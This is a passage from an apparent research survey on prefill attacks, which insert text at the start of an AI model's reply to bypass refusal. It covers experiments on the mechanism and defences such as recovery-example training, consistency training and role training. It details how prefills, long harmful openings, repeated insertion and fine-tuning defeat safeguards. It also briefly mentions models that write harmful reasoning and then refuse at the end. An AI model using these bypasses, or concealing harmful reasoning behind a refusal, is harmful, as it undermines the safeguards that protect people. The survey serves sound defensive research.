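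Two late-2026 papers suggest that safety training need not be shallow. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to use their reasoning for safety. It reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety data, but very low on general questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, trains a model to assess the conversation before answering. The change from that training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. Divergence measures how much training changed the model, and a large change may not be robust. Someone running the model locally can overwrite the decision as easily as the opening of a reply. In *ShallowDefend*'s own tests, doing so made replies safer in some cases and less safe in others, although the training had also made the reply after the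 decision harder to steer.

### What a prefill does inside the model

Shallow alignment describes behaviour, but it doesn't explain whether a model that complies after a prefill still recognises the request as harmful. Kwon examined this in a series of experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model on which one generic phrase of agreement cut refusals from 100% to 3%.

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation can depend on its own token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. A prefill comes after the request, so it doesn't change any of the request's activations and can't hide the harm in the request from the model.

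Kwon tested whether the model had registered the harm strongly before it replied. The test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, trained to tell harmful from harmless requests at the last token before the reply. Given one of each, the probe scored the harmful request higher 99.6% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that the model answered under the prefill had an average harm score of 0.975, while harmless requests averaged 0.055. Mistaking harmful requests for harmless ones is therefore evidently not why the model complied.

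The harm signal still influences the outcome when the attack is weak. Under a milder prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the probe's score modestly predicted which it would refuse. Depending on the layer, the probe ranked a refused request above an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. Kwon concludes that a full-strength prefill overpowers the signal, although 70 requests is a small sample for that conclusion.

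#### Putting the signal back

Kwon next added the harm signal to the activations of the reply while the model was under attack. Adding it throughout the reply brought refusal back to 41%, and adding it to the first half alone brought it to 42%. Adding it to the second half gave only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to a single token at the start gave 9%. Whether the model refuses therefore seems to depend on a short stretch near the beginning of the reply.

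"Reply" here means the prefill and the next 18 tokens, so its first half is the prefill plus about seven generated tokens. The experiment did not test the two halves of a long answer. The signal had to be added at the prefill's own positions, because adding it only to tokens the model had generated restored at most 3% of refusals. The same intervention restored refusal on 86% of requests when the prefill was a very short agreement, but on at most 12% when the agreement was longer and more specific.

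Some of the recovery comes simply from disturbing the model. In a related run, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, while random signals of the same strength restored 14% on average. Kwon also replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with one typical of harmful requests. This restored refusal on every request, but so did an activation typical of harmless requests.

Restoring the model's own refusal state worked better. Using 260 requests, Kwon averaged the model's activations early in the reply when it was refusing and when it was complying under the prefill, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the first half of the reply on 100 other requests raised refusal from about zero to 74%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. A random change of equal size restored no refusals. On Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters,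 the refusal rate was 69% with the difference added and 2% with a random change. So the model can still refuse after a prefill if it is put into the right state early enough.

#### Cutting the link to the prefill

Those experiments show that refusal can be recovered, but not how the prefill suppresses it. The prefill may disable a safety mechanism learned in training, or the model may simply be continuing the text in front of it. To distinguish between these possibilities, Kwon intervened on attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

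Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill, which raised refusal from 3% to 24%. In a control that blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the input, refusal was 1%. Blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply had almost no effect. The block does not affect the first generated token, because the model computes that token from the last token of the prefill. The experiment therefore tests how compliance continues, not how it starts.

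The decisive comparison used base models, which have no safety training for a prefill to bypass. The table shows the share of continuations that Kwon's automated check flagged for harmful content.

| Model | Prefill, no intervention | Early attention to the prefill blocked | Equal attention elsewhere blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 64% | 25% | 64% |
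| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Cutting the link caused about as large a drop in the base models as in the chat model. This suggests that the prefill does not work mainly by suppressing a safety mechanism, since the base models lack one. In all three models, the harmful text depends on the model referring back to its opening and continuing from it. Safety training affects what happens when the link is cut, since the chat model sometimes refuses, while the base model's continuation only degrades. A test of the model's other main component, the layers that process each token separately, supported the same conclusion.

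Ordinary continuation leaves a small part of the effect unexplained. When the block took probability away from complying, about 24% of it went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training has therefore left some tendency to refuse that survives the prefill. Kwon could not tell whether the prefill actively suppresses this tendency or whether it is only a default that appears when compliance fails. Kwon also did not find a compact component that the attack might be disabling. Switching off any one of the small Qwen model's 336 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, left refusal of plain requests intact. Individual neurons have not been tested.

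### How much weight the internal evidence can bear

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing, as it finds a separate direction in the activations for each. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it treats the instruction as harmful.

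*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern during generation in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It studies attacks that reword the request, which can hide the harm in a way a prefill cannot. Rewriting a request in more innocent terms, for instance, lowered the harm signal before the reply began. The harm signal returned while the model was writing the harmful answer, and for two of the three attacks the refusal signal also returned strongly, but the model still complied. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal arrives too late to change the model's course. That matches Kwon's finding about the early part of the reply, though *HARC*'s evidence for the timing comes from reading activations in successful attacks, not from changing them.

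The evidence for Kwon's account of the mechanism is still limited. It comes from one independent researcher, who ran the full set of experiments on only two models, both under 4 billion parameters. The results were already less clear at 7 billion parameters, where the chat version of Qwen2.5 still refused 24% of harmful requests under the prefill. Blocking attention to the prefill did not raise that figure, although it did remove the harmful content. Nobody has repeated the attention experiment on models as large as those at the start of the survey by Struppek and colleagues, or on models that reason at length before they answer.

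The requests are also narrow. They come from AdvBench, whose entries share a blunt, imperative style, and the probe learned that style along with the harm. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on harmful requests from another test set with different phrasing. This doesn't undermine the comparison with and without a prefill, which uses the same requests in both conditions, but the claim that the model registers the harm is well supported only for requests whose harm is plain. The causal experiments also used essentially one kind of prefill, a generic agreement, which was among the weakest in the survey of newer models. A fake system message or an invented citation might work partly through other mechanisms.

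### What a defence has to change

More of the usual safety training would make the model even less likely to produce the first harmful token, but a prefill would still bypass that training. If the attack works mainly by ordinary continuation, developers also have no broken safety component to repair. They can't train away the model's tendency to continue text, because every coherent answer depends on it.

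A defence can therefore intervene in two places. The first is what the model does after a harmful opening, which developers can change most directly by training on recovery examples, in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The results of Lyu and colleagues imply that the model must be able to make this turn anywhere in the reply, not only near the start. The second is the model's internal representation of harm, which the prefill leaves intact. A monitor can read this representation from the request before the reply begins, or training can tie it more firmly to refusal while the model writes. The J-Anchor defence of Yang and colleagues likewise addresses refusal signals that fade during generation.

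Someone who runs the model locally can leave out any monitor. To defend against that attacker, the weights themselves have to make the model refuse when it detects harm, even after the attacker inserts words the model would never have chosen.

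## Fine-tuning models to refuse after a harmful opening

Developers can teach a model to refuse after a prefill by training it on recovery examples, which are replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024, the success rate of prefills of 5 to 40 tokens fell from roughly half to under 5%. Later methods change the training objective and sometimes do a little better. The protection is part of the weights, so it comes with every download of the model. But it weakens as the harmful opening gets longer, and a little further training can undo most of it.

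### How a recovery example works

Each example is built from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Ordinary safety training uses only x and r, and teaches the model to write r straight after x. A recovery example inserts the first k tokens of h between x and r, and the model learns to write r from that point.

Qi's team collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing set of red-teaming data (attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour). Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy of it that no longer refused wrote the harmful answers. The team also took harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and had the original chat model answer them. Training then minimises

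α × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

In the first part, P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) is the probability that the model writes the refusal after the request and k harmful tokens. Its negative logarithm is near zero when the probability is near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. E is the average over the training examples and, in the first part, over random draws of k. In the second part, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it. The weight α balances the two parts. The team chose 0.2, which in practice meant 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each batch.

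The loss uses the harmful tokens only as context, so the model is not trained to generate them.

The team drew k, the length of the harmful opening, at random each time. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example and maintains the model's normal refusals. Otherwise every value from 1 to 100 was equally likely, so the model was trained to refuse after openings of many different lengths. The procedure takes little compute. Ten passes over 256 triplets take 160 training steps, and only about 1,280 of the examples used in those steps contain a harmful opening.

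The harmless examples discourage the model from refusing everything. Refusing everything could give a very low loss on the first part alone, but it would raise the loss on the second part, because the model would then give a low probability to its own earlier answers. The second part also trains the model to continue harmless replies that have already begun, since the loss for an answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it. Legitimate uses of prefilling depend on that ability.

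#### One example, step by step

Suppose the harmful answer begins "First, take [item A] and combine it with [item B]", and count each word or bracket as one token. The random draw gives k = 3. The model then sees the request followed by this reply:

`First, take [item A] I cannot help with that request.`

The loss excludes the first three tokens. Before training, the model gives most of the probability to words like "and" that continue the sentence, so "I" might have a probability of 0.001. "I" then adds −log 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss. The later words add much less, because the model can already complete a refusal that begins "I cannot". Training therefore mostly raises the probability of switching from complying to refusing. Once "I" has a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.1 to the loss.

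Lyu and colleagues showed that training changes the model strongly where a refusal starts and weakly where it continues. The refusal always starts at position 1 in an ordinary safety example, but at position k+1 in a recovery example, after k tokens of harmful text. This helps explain why recovery examples change the model at positions that ordinary safety training barely affects.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the training text is not coherent English, but they think this makes it useful because ordinary training data would rarely contain such text.

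### Results on Llama 2

The table gives the attack success rates that Qi and colleagues measured before and after the extra training.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
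| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, as the team had intended. General usefulness fell slightly. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

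Optimised suffixes, the computer-generated strings that an attacker adds to the request, still succeeded in 18% to 19% of cases. One reason may be that the suffix search ran against the hardened model itself, while the prefills were fixed in advance. The suffix figures are also close to a worst case, because they average the three most successful of ten runs. All the rates count only answers that GPT-4 rated at the highest of five harm levels, so they exclude milder failures.

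These results are now mostly of historical interest. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models of similar size are more vulnerable to prefills. The team also called its set-up sub-optimal because, without access to Meta's training data or methods, it could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model rather than include them in safety training from the start.

### Finishing the training at later positions

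In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the 2026 conference version of their work, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues try to repair the later positions without recovery examples. They argue that early tokens get more correction because they influence more predictions. In a 200-token reply, the first token feeds into 199 later predictions and the 190th into only ten. Late predictions also depend on a lot of earlier text, which they think dilutes each correction.

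The team finds the unfinished places by comparing the chat model with its base model and looking for base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In a test on Llama 3 models, harmful contexts had about 45 of these tokens at the start of a reply and 35 further on, while harmless contexts had about 30 and 25. Most of the common ones were punctuation, line breaks and everyday words rather than harmful terms, so the measure picks up differences in style as well as in safety.

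The training loss has two terms:

KL(student, teacher) + a × λ × Σ zᵥ²

The student is the model in training. The second term sums over the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly at that point in a harmful answer, and pulls the student's raw score zᵥ for each token v towards zero. λ sets the term's basic strength, and a increases that strength where more of the vocabulary is base-favoured.

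The first term keeps the student close to a teacher, which limits the damage to other abilities. The teacher is a formula rather than a separate network, and its score for each token is 1.2 times the chat model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's. If the chat model scores a token at 2 and the base model scores it at 5, the teacher's score is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. The formula therefore amplifies whatever chat training changed. The team applied the penalty to 330 pairs of harmful requests and answers, and the teacher term to school mathematics problems.

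On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the prefill success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5%. Newer models were much more vulnerable to begin with, and improved less evenly:

- Llama-3.1-8B went from 90.1% to 14.8%.
- Qwen-2.5-7B went from 85.9% to 44.3%.
- Qwen-3-8B went from 96.1% to 16.4%.

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by less than one point on every model.

The method's advantage over recovery examples is unproven. The team compared the two only on Llama 2, where Qi's method reached 0.8% and the team's reached 0.5%, a gap too small to matter. The remaining 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty completes unfinished safety training. The team's benchmarks for the hardened models test knowledge and common sense, so they would not reveal over-refusal.

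One result on Qwen-3-8B suggests that retraining produced a real change in behaviour. Out of 384 prefilled requests, the original model explicitly discussed safety in 145 replies, but 136 of those were still harmful, typically because the discussion came after the harmful content. The retrained model discussed safety in 231 replies, of which 35 were harmful.

### Separating refusal from unlearning

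*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps recovery examples and adds a second objective that makes the harmful answer itself less likely. The work starts from a flaw in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between a better and a worse reply. Write R(y) for the probability the model now gives reply y, divided by the probability it gave before training. The push towards the refusal r then has the weight

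R(h)^β / ( R(r)^β + R(h)^β )

where h is the harmful answer and β is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. At the start both ratios are 1 and the weight is one half. Suppose training makes the harmful answer 10,000 times less likely and leaves the refusal exactly where it was. R(h)^β is then 0.01, and the weight drops to about 0.01. The model has almost stopped learning to refuse, although its refusals are no more likely than before. The probability it took from that harmful answer may have gone to some other harmful answer.

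Dual-objective training, which the team calls DOOR, splits the two aims into separate terms:

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − (2/β) × log σ( −β × log R(h) )

The first term is Qi's recovery loss, again with a random depth. The second is negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and its effect on the model weakens too. In the example above, that effect would drop to about a fiftieth of its initial strength, so training does not keep distorting the model to suppress an answer it would hardly ever write. The first term keeps its full weight throughout. As in Qi's method, a further term on harmless examples preserves general ability.

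A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates the refusal term on the tokens that matter most for turning back. Each refusal token gets the weight

( P*(token) / P₀(token) )^(1/τ)

where P* is the probability from a model that has already had safety training, P₀ is the probability from the reference model, and τ is 5. A token that the safer model considers 32 times more likely counts double, since 32^(1/5) = 2. A token that both models consider equally likely has a weight of 1. Words such as "cannot" just after a harmful opening tend to get large weights, although the team found the weights somewhat noisy.

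The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B. The multi-turn attack approaches the harmful request gradually over a conversation. XSTest is a set of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so a lower refusal rate is better there.

| Training | Prefill success | Optimised suffix success | Multi-turn success | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
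| Recovery examples alone (Qi's method) | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Recovery examples account for most of the gain against prefills, cutting the attack success rate by 47.6 points. The unlearning term and token weights together cut it by another 3.7 points. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 1.0% with recovery examples alone and 0.5% with W-DOOR. The unlearning term and token weights help more against suffixes than against prefills. None of the methods is very effective against multi-turn attacks on Llama, possibly because the training data contained no long conversations.

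"Unlearning" here means that the model gives a lower probability to particular harmful answers. The experiments do not test whether the model still has the underlying knowledge.

A more general improvement in refusal can also make prefills less successful, but it may not protect every model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defence designed for attacks in the user's turn and found that it lowered the average success rate of prefills across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. Prefills still succeeded between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on Llama3-8B, and the paper concludes that some models may still need explicit training against them. *INSEP* (2026) added a prefill term to several other defences and found that such training combined easily with them.

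### Openings longer than the training examples

A model that learned to switch to a refusal within the first hundred tokens of a harmful response may not do so after five hundred. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples whose harmful opening was always 50 tokens long. Against the trained model, prefills of 25 tokens succeeded 3.8% of the time, those of 50 tokens 9.0%, and those of 100 tokens 20.9%. A control model trained on the same number of ordinary refusal examples failed on 75% to 84% of requests, so the recovery training helped a great deal at every length.

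The ability to refuse after a harmful opening transferred less well to harmful text later in the reply. When Lyu's team let the model begin a refusal and then inserted harmful text, the attack succeeded 18.4% of the time with 25 inserted tokens and 34.3% with 100. Fine-tuning with random depths, as in Qi's method, might work better than using a fixed depth, but the team left this for future work.

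In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer harmful openings on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by Qi's method. It refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but only 47% to 61% of the time after 500, depending on the test set. The unmodified model refused at most 1.3% of the time after 500 tokens. The team counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a reply that changed the subject or refused in unusual words would count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure and starts an arms race over length.

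Protection often weakens as the prefilled text gets longer, but results from reasoning models suggest that this is not inevitable. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains these models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, and reports safety scores after prefilled reasoning of various lengths. On DS-Qwen-7B, the score fell from 74.8 after 50 tokens to 44.3 after 750. On Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 87.7 to 84.9, while the same model without this training scored below 8 at both lengths.

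Long harmful openings are also harder for the attacker to produce. Zhang's team had to fine-tune a GPT model to misbehave in order to generate 500-token openings. An attacker who already has a model that will write such text gains from attacking a second one only if the second can provide information the first can't. This limits the damage from very long prefills, though less so when someone running models locally pairs a weak uncensored model with a much stronger one.

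### Refusals that are likely but not certain

The recovery loss makes refusal more probable but never guarantees it, and its gradient shrinks as refusal becomes more probable. When the first word of the refusal has a probability of 0.97, the gradient on that word's logit is only 3% of its maximum, so the remaining 3% chance of a different first word may persist through a lot of further training.

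Someone running the model locally can retry as often as they like, so it matters whether the remaining failures are spread over all requests or concentrated in a few. Qi's prefill results don't show which, because they are averages for a single prefill at each length. The nearest evidence comes from the attack that varies the sampling settings and counts the worst of dozens of replies to each request. After training, it still succeeded on 11.3% of the HEx-PHI requests without any prefill.

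An attacker can also let the model refuse, then insert a new harmful opening after the refusal or in place of it. Struppek and colleagues list testing this attack as future work. Lyu tried a similar attack, inserting text into half-finished refusals, which succeeded 18% to 34% of the time. This suggests that a model that recovers once will not always recover again.

### Side effects on ordinary use

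A mid-sentence refusal is a nuisance when the model has misjudged a legitimate answer, such as one about drug interactions. The way recovery examples are built could encourage such mistakes, because the first few tokens of a harmful answer are often innocuous, perhaps just a heading or the start of a list. When k is small, the example therefore teaches the model to refuse after an opening that contains nothing harmful. In Qi's scheme, one in twenty inserted openings has five tokens or fewer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these mistakenly learned transitions to refusal explain why W-DOOR refuses more XSTest requests than the original model.

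Recovery examples alone do not clearly raise over-refusal. In Zhao's tests, Qi's method slightly lowered it on both models. Zhang and colleagues also found a decrease on Gemma-2-9B, where the XSTest refusal rate fell from 14.0% to 12.8% after the training, but they report an increase on Llama 2. Zhao's rates are about 40% even for unmodified models, so the two teams probably scored the test differently, and only the changes within each study are informative. The only measure of usefulness that Qi's team reported for the hardened model was AlpacaEval, which consists of everyday requests and would hardly detect over-refusal.

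Over-refusal also need not increase with robustness. In Zhao's runs, Gemma gained most of its protection against prefills in the first of ten passes over the data, and over-refusal then tended to decline as training continued. A developer who stops training as soon as the attack fails may therefore release a model that refuses more harmless requests than necessary.

### Why the protection survives download, and when it is lost

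Recovery training changes only the model's weights, so the defence needs no separate program at run time, and someone running the model locally has no setting that turns it off. The retrained weights determine the probabilities of the next token whatever software that person uses and whatever text they insert.

Someone who can change the weights can remove the new behaviour with further training. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their hardened model on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests. The original chat model did so for 88.9% after the same fine-tuning, but 55.2% is still far too high to count as protection. They also designed a fine-tuning objective that limits changes to the model's first few output tokens. This can help a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but it doesn't protect against someone who trains the model on their own hardware.

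Users can remove the defence by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the hardened Gemma-2-9B on ordinary Alpaca instructions, and after 50 steps its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi's team, however, had found that a hardened Llama 2 stayed safer than the original after harmless fine-tuning. After training on dialogue summaries, for instance, the hardened model answered 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original. The results are compatible if Qi's figures, as the set-up suggests, come from plain requests without a prefill. In that case, harmless fine-tuning may leave a model able to refuse at the start of a reply but remove its ability to stop partway through. Many people adapt open-weight models to their own tasks, so a developer who relies on recovery training should test prefills on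 fine-tuned copies as well as on the released model.

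## Training refusal to hold for openings the model has not seen

A developer can train a model to refuse after particular prefills, but an attacker can use different ones. Several recent methods therefore train the model in behaviour meant to carry over to unfamiliar openings, such as ignoring inserted text, acting in character or checking its own answer. Models trained in these ways often did well in their developers' tests, but most of those tests covered only one or two kinds of opening. They therefore provide little evidence of how the models would respond to an attacker who tries many.

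Training lowers an average, while the attacker looks for a maximum. If D is the developer's collection of openings and A is everything an attacker could type, training roughly lowers

average over p in D of P(harmful answer | x, p)

while the attacker wants the opening that gives

max over p in A of P(harmful answer | x, p)

The average can be close to zero while the maximum is close to one.

### Four ways an opening can be new

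An opening can use new wording for a familiar approach. To test whether refusal holds against such openings, *INSEP* redraws each request's opening from a pool of 86 at every training step, then evaluates the model on openings outside the pool.

An opening can also follow a new strategy. A model that has learned to refuse after an opening that agrees to help may still comply after a fake system message. A developer could train on some of the 23 strategies from Struppek and colleagues and save the rest for testing.

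The third possibility is an opening longer than any in training. For example, the hardened Gemma model that Zhang and colleagues tested refused much less often after 500 harmful tokens than after 100.

Finally, the attacker can insert text at a new stage of the reply, such as the answer when training covered only the reasoning. Changing the stage can by itself make prefills far more effective, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B when the reasoning stage was empty.

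Many studies test new requests with familiar kinds of opening. This shows whether the model recognises harm in requests it has not seen, but reveals little about whether it would still refuse after an unfamiliar opening.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave with an inserted opening as it does without one. The developer runs the original model on the request alone and the model in training on the request plus a prefill, then penalises the difference:

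average of d( f(x), f(x, p) )

Here f is whatever the developer measures in the model, and d measures distance. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* compares four choices of f, three of which are inside the network. In each layer, attention and the MLP (which processes each token separately) add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

The paper scores each variant by its prefill attack rate:

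P(comply | x, p) − P(comply | x)

If a model answers 10% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 62% after a prefill, the rate is 52%. A model that answers half of them with or without a prefill has a rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the model also refuses plain requests.

| Variant | What has to match | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 52% | 36% |
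| Activation consistency (ACT) | The residual stream at every layer | 50% | 80% |
| Attention consistency (AttCT) | How strongly each token attends to earlier ones | 46% | 36% |
| MLP consistency (MLPCT), combined with BCT | Values inside each MLP | 0% | 0% |
| Output consistency (BCT) | Probabilities of the next token | 0% | 0% |

The three internal variants fail on their own because they compare the two runs only at the tokens of the request, where a later prefill changes nothing. The two runs therefore match before training starts, and the loss is already zero. A zero loss should leave the model unchanged, so Gemma's rise to 80% under ACT must come from something else in the training. MLPCT alone made the model worse, and the team kept it only to hold the processing of the request steady while BCT provides the defence.

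BCT, short for bias-augmented consistency training, acts where the prefill has its effect. It takes the original model's probabilities for the first token of a reply and trains the new model to give those same probabilities at successive points inside the opening. For a prefill of k tokens, the loss is

(1/k) × Σ KL( P₀(· | x), P(· | x, p₁, …, pⱼ) ), summed over j = 0 to k − 1

where P₀ is the original model, P is the model in training and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the original model would begin its reply with "I", as in "I cannot", with probability 0.95. Training then pushes the probability of "I" towards 0.95 after the first inserted token, after the second, and so on. A recovery example, by contrast, places the refusal at one depth. The sum stops just before the last inserted token, so it never directly covers the first token the model generates freely. The method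 relies on the new habit extending one place further.

Because the training target is the model's own behaviour, BCT needs no written refusals, but it also copies the model's mistakes. If the original model answers a harmful request when asked plainly, BCT trains the new model to answer it too. The team added a small loss term that trains on ordinary refusals, to keep the model from becoming more compliant with harmful requests.

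The team applied this loss only to prefills on harmful requests. On harmless requests, it would teach the model to start its reply afresh instead of continuing a JSON record that a developer had opened. A general quality score for Llama fell from 0.594 to 0.586, which is reassuring about ordinary use but doesn't show whether legitimate prefills still work.

The zeros in the table come from 50 pairs of a request and an opening. For training, an uncensored Gemma model wrote openings for ClearHarm requests, following the survey's 23 strategies. The test used AdvBench requests, so the requests were new, but the paper does not say that the team held out any strategy. With only 50 pairs, even if the model refused every time, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

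The paper also tested Gemma after training it on other problems without using any prefills. The untrained model's prefill attack rate on ClearHarm requests was 52%. BCT against attacks in the user's turn lowered it to 34%, and so did MLPCT against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* also found partial transfer, using openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Training on other problems can evidently give a model some resistance to prefills, but too little to rely on.

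### Training a role in place of refusal phrases

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) suspect that models learn refusal as a stock opening phrase because developers train them on such phrases. They propose instead safe-role internalisation, which trains the model to be a particular character, and they expect refusal to follow from that character's values.

Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, wrote a description of a kind, honest and polite person who is also competent at most tasks. It then answered about 600 items from personality and values questionnaires in that role. These items suit the purpose because, unlike answers to factual questions, the answers depend on the character. Qwen3-Max also rewrote the items as everyday situations, so that a statement about making friends easily became a question about moving to a new neighbourhood. The training data include only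 240 harmful requests, which the character refuses by appealing to principles such as respect for human dignity. The data leave out the role description, so the model being trained has to learn the character from the answers.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on the same 240 requests with ordinary refusals, adding general chat until the two datasets had almost the same number of tokens. Neither dataset contained prefills. The table gives the average attack success rate over three sets of requests when the model's response is prefilled with a single generic agreement to help.

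| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, base | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B, base | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| LRC-4B, base | 24.7% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

Without a prefill, both kinds of training cut Llama's rate to around 3% or less. Adding the prefill raised it by 39.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 15.6 points after role training. This fits the idea that the role shapes more of the reply than its first words, though the study does not measure how far into the reply the training has an effect.

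The results are much weaker for models that have already been through chat training, which are the ones most people download. Role training made the Qwen2.5-3B chat model more vulnerable, raising the share of AdvBench requests it complied with from 34% to 49%. Pang and colleagues think the new role conflicts with behaviour the model has already learned. A developer might avoid the conflict by training the role into the base model before chat training, although most of the tested base models still complied with 16% to 23% of requests after role training.

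To test transfer to unseen kinds of harm, the team trained on 18 of the 36 topics in a Chinese test set and 7 of the 13 in an English one, then compared attack success rates under the prefill on unseen and trained topics. For Qwen2.5-3B on the Chinese set, the unseen-to-trained ratio was 0.86 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.55 after role training. Both ratios are below 1, so attacks succeeded less often on unseen topics. Those topics were probably easier for the model to begin with, so the ratios are better evidence of the difference between the two methods than of how well either transfers. The opening was also the same throughout.

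Including the everyday situations involved a trade-off for Gemma. Without them, the prefill attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the full method. But Gemma then fully answered only 9.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 42.0% for the full method, so much of the extra safety was over-refusal. For Llama, including the situations lowered the attack success rate and increased the share of harmless requests answered.

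Writing the role description into the system instructions, without any training, also cut LRC-4B's rate under the prefill, to 16.7% compared with 5.0% for the trained role. But anyone running the model locally can delete those instructions.

### Recovering from inserted reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, text can also be inserted into its reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly models follow this inserted text. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave safe final answers to 72% of harmful requests, but to 35% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a much weaker model's reasoning.

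RECAP trains the model with reinforcement learning. Some harmful requests come with the start of an unsafe line of reasoning, and some harmless ones with the start of an over-cautious one. The model writes the rest and is rewarded for a good final answer, so it has to abandon the inserted reasoning in both cases. Only the tokens the model wrote count towards the training objective. The model can find its own way to turn back, whereas a recovery example gives it one to copy. The harmless cases discourage it from refusing whenever it finds unfamiliar text in its reasoning.

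Peng and colleagues trained on unsafe reasoning from one model and took the reasoning for the main test from a smaller related model, so the test changed the wording but not the strategy. On StrongREJECT, the trained models' safety scores were over 3% higher than the alternatives' when there was no prefill, and 24% higher when there was one. The trained models also remained robust to two other attacks: replacing the entire reasoning stage, and repeatedly resetting the reasoning with harmful text after the model had begun to recover. The second attack resembles the repeated insertion that Struppek's team left for future work, and it is a harder test than most defences have faced.

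However, the reward and the safety score both depend only on the final answer. A model could write harmful instructions in its reasoning, refuse at the end and still score well, and anyone running it locally could read those instructions. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a reward for safe reasoning to address this. But its test is narrower, because the same procedure, which includes a fixed opening sentence, generates the prefills for both training and evaluation. A low failure rate may mean only that the model has learned to recognise prefills from that procedure.

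### Drafting an answer and then checking it

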